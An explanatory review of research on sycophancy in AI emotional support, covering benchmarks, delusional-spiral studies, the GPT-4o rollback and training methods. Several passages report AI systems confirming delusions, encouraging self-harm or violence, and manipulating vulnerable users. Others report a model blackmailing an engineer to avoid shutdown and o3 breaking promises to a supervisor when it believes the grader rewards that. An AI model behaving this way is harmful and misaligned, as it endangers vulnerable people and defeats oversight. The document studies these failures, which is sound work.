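People often object when they hear "There might be another explanation." *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models responded over longer conversations, in which a simulated user sent five messages and reacted to each reply. In one illustration, a team lead believes a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help writing a complaint. The lead has no evidence about the colleague's intentions but keeps asking the assistant to take their side.

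An LLM judge scored each conversation separately for sycophancy, such as giving in to pressure or adding undeserved praise, and for whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. An assistant would fail on sycophancy if it said the delay was obviously deliberate, and on acknowledgement if it corrected the complaint but ignored the team lead's frustration. This is a better test than ELEPHANT for emotional conversations because sympathy doesn't count against the model.

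With ordinary instructions, the eight models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the scenarios testing it. Seven of them failed on acknowledgement in 5.5% or fewer of the scenarios testing that. The models' most common mistake was to drop a reasonable position when the user insisted without new evidence. The researchers then tried a second prompt that told the models to put accuracy first. They also gave four of the models a third prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows two of those four.

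| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: poor acknowledgement | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The accuracy prompt nearly eliminated sycophancy in these two models, but it made them much colder. Failures of acknowledgement also rose in Claude Fable 5.1, from 1.8% to 12.8%. The combined prompt removed much of the sycophancy without this drawback. Developers can therefore reduce flattery without making an assistant lecture its users, but Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt to fit their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

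The failure rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers deliberately made the test harder. They built two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed on only one version, they kept that one. 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply. This is partly because the simulated user applied most of the pressure later, but it suggests that studies of first replies miss much of the problem. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends.

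The kind of support an assistant gives can change during a conversation, even when the user doesn't push back. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) split 472 Reddit posts into pieces and revealed them one at a time to two small open-weight models. They estimated the user's distress as represented in each model's internal activity. As that estimate rose, both models gave fewer facts and explanations. It is less clear whether validation took their place, because two human raters barely agreed on which replies were validating.

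Anthropic's own tests suggest some improvement in a more recent model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on the company's ten-point sycophancy scale, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, with about 4,000 automated investigations per model. The scale combines excessive praise, agreement and apology, so it can't show whether Opus 5.5 has become less likely to confirm that someone's sister never cared.

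### Distress tied to a false belief

Nobody in the conversation about the sister knows whether the accusation is true. Accepting it may lead the person to lose a relationship. The danger is more immediate when a distressed person also has a delusion, a false belief that persists despite evidence against it, especially if the belief gives them a reason to hurt themselves or refuse treatment.

Clinicians who treat psychosis aim for "non-collusive empathy". They acknowledge how real and frightening the experience feels, avoid agreeing with the delusional belief, and steer the person towards coping, safety and professional help. Blunt contradiction can make someone defensive and damage their trust, so clinicians ask what the person believes and how it affects them, and question the belief only cautiously.

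Suppose a woman says that television broadcasts are telling her to fast, and that she hasn't eaten for three days. "It must be exhausting to carry such an important message" sounds sympathetic but accepts the delusion. A reply that doesn't accept it would be: "Three days without food sounds frightening and exhausting. I don't see the broadcasts the way you do, but I'm worried about you. Who could stay with you while you call a doctor?" This reply leaves the argument about television for later.

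In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models could do this, using 4,200 simulated conversations. They based 30 fictional people on 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion. The beliefs involved a sentient AI, emotional dependence on an AI or a spiritual mission. In each 16-turn conversation, the simulated user grew more distressed and finally talked about suicide, self-harm or harming others.

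Each fictional person appeared in two versions, one with the delusion and one without, both equally distressed, so comparing them shows how the delusion changed the replies. An LLM judge scored whether each reply confirmed the delusion, enabled harm or directed the person to help, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human raters.

When a delusion was present, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and the three smaller open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B) in 53% to 61%. GPT-5.5 was less dismissive of feelings than Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that a model can avoid confirming delusions without being cold.

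The smaller models also directed people to help less often when the person had a delusion. During the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B did so in 37.2% of its replies to people without a delusion but in only 8.3% of its replies to people with one. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the user's distress before replying, every model rated it as moderate in at least 88% of these final turns, even with a delusion present. Aquilina and colleagues call this difference between recognizing distress and acting on it the recognition-intervention gap. It did not appear in GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Llama-3.3-70B, which directed people to help more often when there was a delusion.

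The researchers then looked at unbroken runs of replies that accepted the user's premise. Longer runs were correlated with fewer attempts to direct the person to help in conversations with a delusion (−0.44), and with slightly more in conversations without one (+0.26). This makes sense because an assistant that accepts that someone has lost their job and can't sleep has a reason to suggest help, but it loses that reason if it accepts that doctors are part of a conspiracy.

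Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder to intervene later. Differences between models may instead explain some of the −0.44 association, because the models that accepted delusions most often also directed people to help least often.

Long runs of emotional validation also went with fewer safety interventions, to the same degree in both kinds of conversation. Comfort therefore didn't distinguish the delusional conversations, but it could still do harm if the assistant kept offering sympathy to someone in danger. This result is less certain because the judge and the human raters agreed less about validation than about safety.

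### Asking the model to check before it replies

An obvious remedy is to make a model assess the user before it answers. Aquilina and colleagues tried seven additions to their basic prompt on the four open-weight models. Most added a separate step and gave the result to the model before it wrote its reply.

| Addition | Confirmation of the delusion | Directing people to help |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's distress | No significant reduction | More often |
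| Assess whether the user has a delusion | No significant reduction | No significant change |
| Write advice on how to reply | No significant reduction | No significant change |
| Assess distress, then write advice | No significant reduction | More often |
| Assess delusion, then write advice | Reduced | More often |
| Summarise the conversation | Slightly more, though the researchers report no significant effect | Less often |
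| General safety instructions | No significant reduction | More often |

Assessing distress made models less likely to enable harm, but only when the user had no delusion. In one example, a model correctly identified the distress and still enabled passive self-harm. Agreement with the delusion fell significantly only when models assessed the delusion and then wrote advice. Even then, safety interventions remained below their level in conversations without delusions.

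The method also depends on a model recognising delusions, and the models that most need this extra check are among the worst at it. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly labelled 62% of messages from distressed people without delusions as delusional. A person grieving for a parent, or describing real persecution, could then get a cautious reply meant for someone with delusions.

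These comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, because the simulated user reacted to each reply and the conversations diverged. An assistant that handled turn 6 better might have faced an easier message at turn 12. The simulations also can't show whether a reply would make a real person's psychosis worse.

### Spirals in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest close study of real cases. It analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. The participants or their families had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, and all the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The researchers described 28 behaviours, used a Gemini model to look for them in every message, and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. Gemini agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another.

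More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had some marker of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts about a third of the time.

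Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who already felt attached may have talked longer and expressed their attachment more often.

These logs show that agreement, affection and delusion can occur together in severe cases. They can't show how common such cases are, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed and had no comparison group. A chatbot might be just as flattering with thousands of people who never develop a delusion. The team gathered the logs between September 2025 and January 2026, so they are also weak evidence about newer models.

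*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a user who weighs every piece of evidence perfectly can become confident of a false belief after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. This user is an "ideal Bayesian", which means they revise a belief according to how much more likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

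A simple calculation shows how agreement can mislead a careful reasoner. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that their sister has never cared about them. They assume that the assistant is impartial and twice as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false, so each agreement should double the odds. After five agreements, the odds have risen from 1:4 to 8:1, and the person is 89% sure. But if the assistant would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, its replies are not evidence for it, and the person should still be at 20%.

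Chandra and colleagues tested two possible remedies in their model: preventing the chatbot from making false claims and warning the user that it might be sycophantic. Neither eliminated the spiralling. Banning false claims isn't enough because an assistant can still mislead by choosing which true ones to mention. For example, it could bring up every birthday a user's sister forgot and leave out the year she sang to them over the phone. Users who have been warned know that some of the agreement is worthless, but they don't learn which part from the warning.

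The result shows that users can spiral even when their reasoning is sound. It doesn't establish how often this happens to real people, who may be more gullible than the ideal reasoner or far more stubborn.

### When agreement is the right reply

An assistant can still take sides. The rubric that Chi and colleagues used includes "you didn't do anything to deserve it" in an example of strong moral endorsement, yet this may be exactly what someone needs to hear after a partner has hit them. The researchers say that moral agreement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly.

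An assistant has better grounds for judging what someone did than why they did it. If a user says that their employer hasn't paid them for a month's work, the assistant can say, based on that account, that this is wrong and probably illegal. It can't know that the employer despises the user or will never change. The rubric has the same distinction, with "That was unfair" scored as a moral judgement and a confident claim about motives scored as endorsing an appraisal.

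An assistant can also agree on the condition that the user's facts are right, as in "If he reads your messages and stops you seeing your friends, that is controlling behaviour." This supports the user without claiming to have investigated. When someone may be in danger, the assistant should say this plainly and not look for a kinder explanation, because wrongly doubting a victim usually does much more harm than believing an exaggerated complaint.

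Agreeing with users can also mean siding against them when they blame themselves. A woman who says "I shouldn't have provoked him" is judging herself, and an assistant that accepts this judgement out of sympathy will make her self-blame seem justified, so it needs to disagree with her to support her.

A test that only penalises agreement will miss these cases. A model that told every user they were in the wrong would get a perfect score for moral sycophancy on ELEPHANT. Pulipaka and colleagues avoid this by also penalising an assistant that refuses to change its view after the user provides good evidence, such as a verified message in which the colleague admits to delaying the work on purpose. None of their eight models failed in this way, with either the ordinary prompt or the accuracy prompt. The models had much more trouble withholding agreement when the evidence didn't support the user.

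## Training an assistant to make the distinction

Prompt instructions can curb unwarranted agreement, but they can also make an assistant colder, and the habit comes from training. To change it, a developer has to describe the replies they want, create examples of them, reward them, and check that the assistant also gives such replies in conversations unlike the examples.

### Writing down the behaviour

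OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, explains at length what Anthropic wants from its Claude models and why.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect their assistants to give emotional support without replacing other people. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists supporting users in mental health discussions among the defaults of the February 2025 version. In October 2025 OpenAI made it more explicit that the model should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles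 for users aged 13 to 17. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

Both companies also discourage flattery. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should be "a firm sounding board", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. Askell and Carlsmith rule out even white lies, though Claude may keep an opinion to itself. An assistant following that rule can reflect someone's hurt without saying what it thinks of their sister, but it can't comfort them by confirming an accusation it doubts. Askell told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for a person, provided it isn't harsh.

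The constitution's guidance on long-term wellbeing allows any reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". This test is sensible but hard to apply when someone has just typed, "You're the only one who listens."

These principles are too general to train on directly. "Avoid sycophancy" doesn't settle whether "It makes sense that you're hurt" is sycophantic, and experts disagree about that. "Respect real-world relationships" could lead an assistant to defend the sister, or a violent partner. A developer needs a narrower description of how the assistant should respond in conversations about distress. It should cover each decision about the next reply, from checking for danger to adding something when the person is stuck, and specify when the assistant may agree.

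Each instruction should come with its reason. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a model that learns to always recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't help the person. They worry that the model would learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

### Building matched examples

If every sad user in the training data is mistaken and every calm one is right, a model may learn to treat sadness as a sign that the user is wrong. Matched examples prevent this by keeping the feeling the same and changing the evidence for the user's belief.

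| What the person writes | Appraisal | Reply to train towards |
|---|---|---|
| "My sister didn't call on my birthday. Last week she told me she wants no contact. She's cut me off." | Sound | "She told you she wanted no contact, and then your birthday passed in silence. That's a painful way to lose a sister." |
| "My sister didn't call on my birthday. She has never cared about me." | Doubtful | "It hurt when the day went by. I can't tell from one missed call how she feels about you. What happened the last time you spoke?" |
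| "My sister didn't call on my birthday. She was in surgery all day, but she'd have called if she cared." | False | "You missed hearing from her, and that can hurt even when there's a reason. She couldn't have called from surgery." |

The replies are about equally warm, so the model can't choose between them by detecting that the user is hurt. It has to assess the evidence for the user's belief. The training set also needs examples of people who wrongly blame themselves.

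Longer examples can teach a model when to do more than reflect. At the first turn, "She has never cared" might call for a reflection. If the person repeats it at the ninth turn and has added nothing since the third, a concrete question might be better. The developer should pair that conversation with one of the same length in which the person keeps remembering new things and the right reply is to go on listening. Otherwise the model may learn to intervene whenever a conversation reaches turn nine.

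Real conversations show which situations to include in training. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. One common form was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

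Users also pushed back more often in relationship conversations (21%) than in other areas (15% on average). Across all the guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations based on the kinds of pressure it had seen, such as criticism of Claude's first answer or a lot of one-sided detail.

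### Detecting when validation is due

Some replies need no validation. In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built M-EDESConv, a large set of English and Japanese conversations, to train models to recognise when validation is called for. They labelled about 6,000 replies by hand as validating or not, trained a classifier on those labels, and used it to label the rest. When people checked a sample of the automatic labels, they agreed with 85% of them.

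MEGUMI is a detector trained to read the conversation so far and predict whether the next reply should validate. One part represents what the message means, and other parts represent its emotion in English and Japanese. For each message, a gate sets a weight *h* between 0 and 1 and combines the two as *h* × meaning + (1 − *h*) × emotion. A final layer turns the result into a yes or no.

The table covers 200 messages, half of which had received a validating reply in the original conversations. Three native speakers of each language judged whether each message called for a validating reply. The first column of figures can be calculated from the other two.

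| Who decided | Chose to validate | Share of those choices that matched the labels | Share of validating moments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | About 67% | 66% | 89% |
| MEGUMI | About 40% | 64% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, no examples | About 96% | 50% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, asked to reason first | About 90% | 53% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, no examples | About 45% | 52% | 47% |

Llama chose validation almost every time, so its choices matched the labels no more often than chance. Judging by its figures, it chose validation for about 90% of the 12,780 messages in the full test set, although only 36% of the original replies were validating. GPT-4.1 Nano's choices depended heavily on the prompt. Both are small, older models, so these rates may not apply to current assistants.

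The labels also exaggerate the excess validation, because they record what listeners did, and the human judges wanted validation more often than those listeners gave it. By the judges' standard, Llama still validated too much, but MEGUMI validated too little. When MEGUMI decided whether to validate and GPT-4.1 Nano wrote the replies, balanced accuracy was 61.5%, only slightly better than the 60% when GPT always wrote a validating reply. Chance is 50%, and the human judges scored 72%.

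The detector also can't separate comfort from agreement, because Pang and colleagues define validation as acknowledging people's thoughts and actions as well as their feelings. A developer could use a detector like MEGUMI to decide whether a reply should open with comfort, but would need another check on whether the reply confirms the person's account.

### Why approval favours agreement

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

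During reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A user who has just written "She has never cared about me" about a sister may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees. Agreement feels like being understood, and the user rates the reply before finding out whether it helped and without hearing the sister's side. Training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose users prefer the agreeing reply in 55 of 100 otherwise equal pairs. A model trained hard to give the reply users are more likely to prefer may end up agreeing nearly every time,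 because in each such pair that is the agreeing reply.

A 2025 experiment by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues suggests that averages can hide harm to a small group of users. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, including some in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded manipulative or harmful replies, the models could learn to identify those users and give them such replies while behaving well with everyone else.

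OpenAI's usual checks also relied partly on approval. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it now calls wrong. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its checks before release. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

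This account doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal was to blame. OpenAI had tested each change separately, found that each looked beneficial, and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. Banning user ratings would be excessive, since a thumbs-down often identifies a reply that failed. Ratings are more useful as a reason to examine a conversation than as proof that a reply was good.

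### Training for warmth alone

A developer might hope to avoid this problem by training only the tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and four open-weight models. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning or accuracy, then trained each model on the rewritten replies.

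The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across models and tasks. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to the error rate, depending on what else the question included.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
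|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. But sadness increased the errors even when the user stated no belief, so sycophancy explains only part of the result.

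Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain why the warm models got worse. The cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, since concise writing can also be more direct. Using a system prompt to tell models to be warm caused similar problems, but they were smaller and less consistent.

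The rewritten replies were supposed to keep every fact, which makes the result more worrying. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing often goes with avoiding contradiction, so a model trained to be warm may also contradict people less. They propose training on examples of warm disagreement, perhaps from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. It is still unclear whether either would work.

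The study mostly used factual questions, whose answers can be looked up, unlike the question of whether a user's sister cares about them. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that the warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice. Commercial developers may use more careful training methods, so the size of the effect could differ in their products.

### Scoring comfort and agreement separately

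A single rating lets a reply make up for false agreement by being kind. Separate scores for comforting, reframing and endorsing make that trade visible. One simple formula is:

**Reward = comfort + *d* × new angle − 2 × unwarranted endorsement**

Each item gets a score from 0 to 2. "New angle" covers reframing, a concrete question, or a small step. The value of *d* is 0 when the person still needs to be heard and 1 when the conversation is stuck. Agreement counts as unwarranted only if the facts in the conversation don't support it. The scores below are illustrative.

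| Reply | Comfort | New angle | Unwarranted endorsement | Reward at the first message | Reward once stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. You deserve a sister who cares, and she has shown you that she doesn't." | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| "That was such a long evening to spend waiting. Of course it hurt." | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "It hurt when she didn't call. What happened the last time you two spoke?" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

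For the first reply, the sum is 2 + 0 − (2 × 2) = −2, so plain comfort is better than the question. For the last reply, once the conversation is stuck, the sum is 1 + (1 × 2) − 0 = 3, so the question is better.

The formula doesn't penalise unfounded doubt, so a reply that questions a clear account of abuse loses no points. Penalising such doubt would require a fourth score. The formula also gives the most weight to unwarranted endorsement, which even clinically trained raters find hard to agree on.

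Matched examples help because whoever wrote the example knows whether the sister was in surgery. The LLM judge can check the reply against those facts instead of guessing how much agreement was reasonable. This won't work for real conversations, where the facts are often missing.

Researchers have tested assistants using separate scores, but published training results mostly involve a combined judgement. In its work on relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each artificial scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 was then half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, in a test where it had to continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic.

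Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, since many things change between models. It used Claude models both to grade the training replies and to classify sycophancy in real conversations. If these models share a flaw, such as mistaking sympathetic agreement for kindness, it could affect both the training and the measurement.

### Clinicians' ratings and later outcomes

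Clinicians can spot mistakes that users and language models miss. OpenAI involved more than 170 experts in psychiatry, psychology and medicine in its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. The update focused on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. The table shows the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules in tests on difficult conversations.

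| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI reported that replies that broke its rules fell by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, and that reliability was over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This reduction is smaller, but the two results may not cover the same model versions or conversations.

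These gains are large, and the situations they cover affect many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% expressed suicidal intent and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was over a million people. But a model could handle all of these conversations correctly and still tell a user who is venting about their family that the user is right about everything.

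Clinicians are too expensive to score millions of replies, and they often disagree with each other. Their time may be better spent correcting training examples and checking whether an LLM judge's scores match their own. They should see whole conversations, because a reply that is excellent at the first turn may not help after three similar ones.

The most direct reward would be based on what happens after the conversation. A 2025 experiment by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried something similar with advice on things like shopping. They trained a model on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the advice, and it served users better than one trained on immediate ratings. But it is much harder to simulate how a person will feel about their sister next week than to simulate a buyer finding that a product lacks a feature they wanted.

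A developer of a support assistant could ask users a week after a conversation how often they had gone over the problem and whether they had decided what to do. The reward shouldn't depend on whether a user called the sister, because staying away may have been the right decision. Many people wouldn't answer, and those who felt worse might be the least likely to. Even with good answers, the developer would struggle to tell which of 40 replies in a conversation had helped. Follow-up answers are therefore more useful at first for choosing between two versions of an assistant than for scoring individual replies.

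### Checking that the lesson carries over

An assistant may respond well to every conversation about a sister in its training data and still agree with the next user that their manager is a narcissist. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas where a model could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved.

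| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that behave well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that also explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The advice examples resembled the test much less than the artificial dilemmas did, but they worked at least as well with far less text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers didn't have Claude reread each answer alongside the constitution and rewrite it. Training on near-copies of the test did not improve behaviour in separate audits, so a developer who did that could end up with a good score and a model that still misbehaves elsewhere.

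For emotional support, this favours replies that state their reasons, such as "I've only heard about one missed call, so I can't tell what she feels." It also suggests adding conversations in which the user is the listener. Someone might ask how to comfort a friend who is convinced his boss hates him, and the assistant could explain how to acknowledge the fear without confirming the belief. Nobody has yet shown that such examples would improve the assistant's own replies to distressed people, and Kutasov and colleagues worked with older models on a very different kind of misconduct.

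After Anthropic's later training on relationship scenarios, sycophancy fell in other areas of personal guidance too. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model may also learn to do whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to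 a supervisor.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded therefore affected its behavior much more later in training. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend on some other tasks, but they studied unreleased versions of one model, so the result may not apply to finished assistants.

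Reward-seeking would weaken both the training and the tests. If a model learns that its grader penalizes the words "You're right about her," it might instead write "You're finally seeing what she's like", which agrees just as much but looks like a reflection. It might also resist users' pressure only when a conversation resembles a sycophancy test. Developers could check for reward-seeking by teaching one copy of the model that graders reward agreement and another that they reward challenge. If the two copies then answered the same distressed person very differently, the model would be responding to the grader more than to the person.

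### When the correction goes too far

A developer who looked only at error rates might choose a cold assistant, because the cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were about as accurate as the originals or better. A person who writes "I still put out two cups in the morning" would then get a correct but unhelpful paragraph about the stages of grief.

Users notice when an assistant becomes less warm. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire GPT-4o, but many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o was then still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and featured in several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

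Those complaints are hard to interpret. Some people had probably lost a source of comfort, while others may have missed being agreed with, and both might describe the new model as cold. Developers can tell the two apart by checking whether the replies still name the feeling accurately and respond to what the person said. The complaints are justified if the replies no longer do this, but otherwise developers shouldn't restore the agreement just because users miss it.

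Lecturing is another way to overcorrect. Askell and Carlsmith warn against moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, adding too many caveats, and doubting people's ability to make their own decisions. An assistant that answers every complaint with "There are two sides to every story" avoids endorsement, but it is still responding automatically. Someone whose employer has withheld a month's pay, for example, doesn't need to consider the employer's feelings.

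Reflexively referring people to professionals is harder to avoid because it looks responsible. The October 2025 update made ChatGPT point people more directly to mental health resources, which is right when someone may be in danger. But responding to ordinary sadness the same way can feel dismissive. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. They can't act on "Consider speaking to a therapist." A better reply would address the problem first and, if more help seems necessary, suggest something within reach, such as a free service or a friend they have mentioned.

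Developers can test for overcorrection with examples where comfort, agreement or company is the right reply. If a new version starts questioning the person whose sister really has cut them off, or refers the bereaved person to a counsellor as soon as they mention the second cup, the training has gone too far, even if the new version has a better sycophancy score.

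## Testing whether an assistant tells them apart

No single test can show whether training has taught an assistant to comfort people without confirming everything they say. An assistant can write excellent individual replies and still keep someone going over the same distress for an hour, and the version inside an app may behave differently from the one the developer tested. The table lists four kinds of test, from cheapest to most expensive.

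| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding single replies** | Whether a reply comforts, adds something or endorses the person's account | Whether the same reply would still suit the person ten turns later |
| **Long conversations with a simulated user** | Whether the assistant changes course when the conversation is stuck | How a real person would feel or respond |
| **An audit of the real product** | What users actually receive, including the effects of the app's own instructions and memory | Whether it helps them |
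| **A randomised trial** | Whether people ruminate less and cope better weeks later | How next month's version will behave |

### Coding single replies

Trainers who assess MI counsellors already have a system for coding replies, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of MI in veterinary practice, calls it the most widely used standard in research and training. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) asks coders to count the questions, simple reflections, complex reflections and a few other behaviours in a random 20-minute segment of a session. Coders also give overall ratings from 1 to 5 for empathy, partnership, encouraging change talk and softening sustain talk.

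A "fair" counsellor offers at least one reflection per question, and 40% of the reflections are complex. A "good" one offers two per question, half of them complex. These thresholds come from expert opinion, not from evidence that clients do better with counsellors who meet them.

A rough count for the two eight-turn conversations about the sister shows how misleading the thresholds can be.

| | Assistant that adopts the person's view | Assistant that asks about details | "Good" threshold |
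|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections | 4 | 4 | |
| Questions | 1 | 3 | |
| Reflections per question | 4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Complex reflections | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The assistant that told the person they don't matter to their sister passes easily, but the one that helped them remember last year's birthday call falls short on the ratio. A strict coder might score it even lower, because Moyers and colleagues don't count a statement that only sets up a question, such as "You kept the phone beside you until midnight." Eight turns are too few for a proper assessment, but a longer conversation in the same style would have the same problem.

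The MITI has a partial safeguard, since a counsellor who spends the session reflecting reasons to drink gets a low rating for softening sustain talk, however skilful the reflections are. But the coder has to know which change the counsellor is working towards. Moyers and colleagues warn that the system is of limited value when the counsellor doesn't want to favour any particular goal, which is an assistant's usual position when someone complains about their sister. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from the New Mexico research centre behind the system, says that the MITI leaves out clients' change talk. The MITI therefore can't show what a reflection led the client to say.

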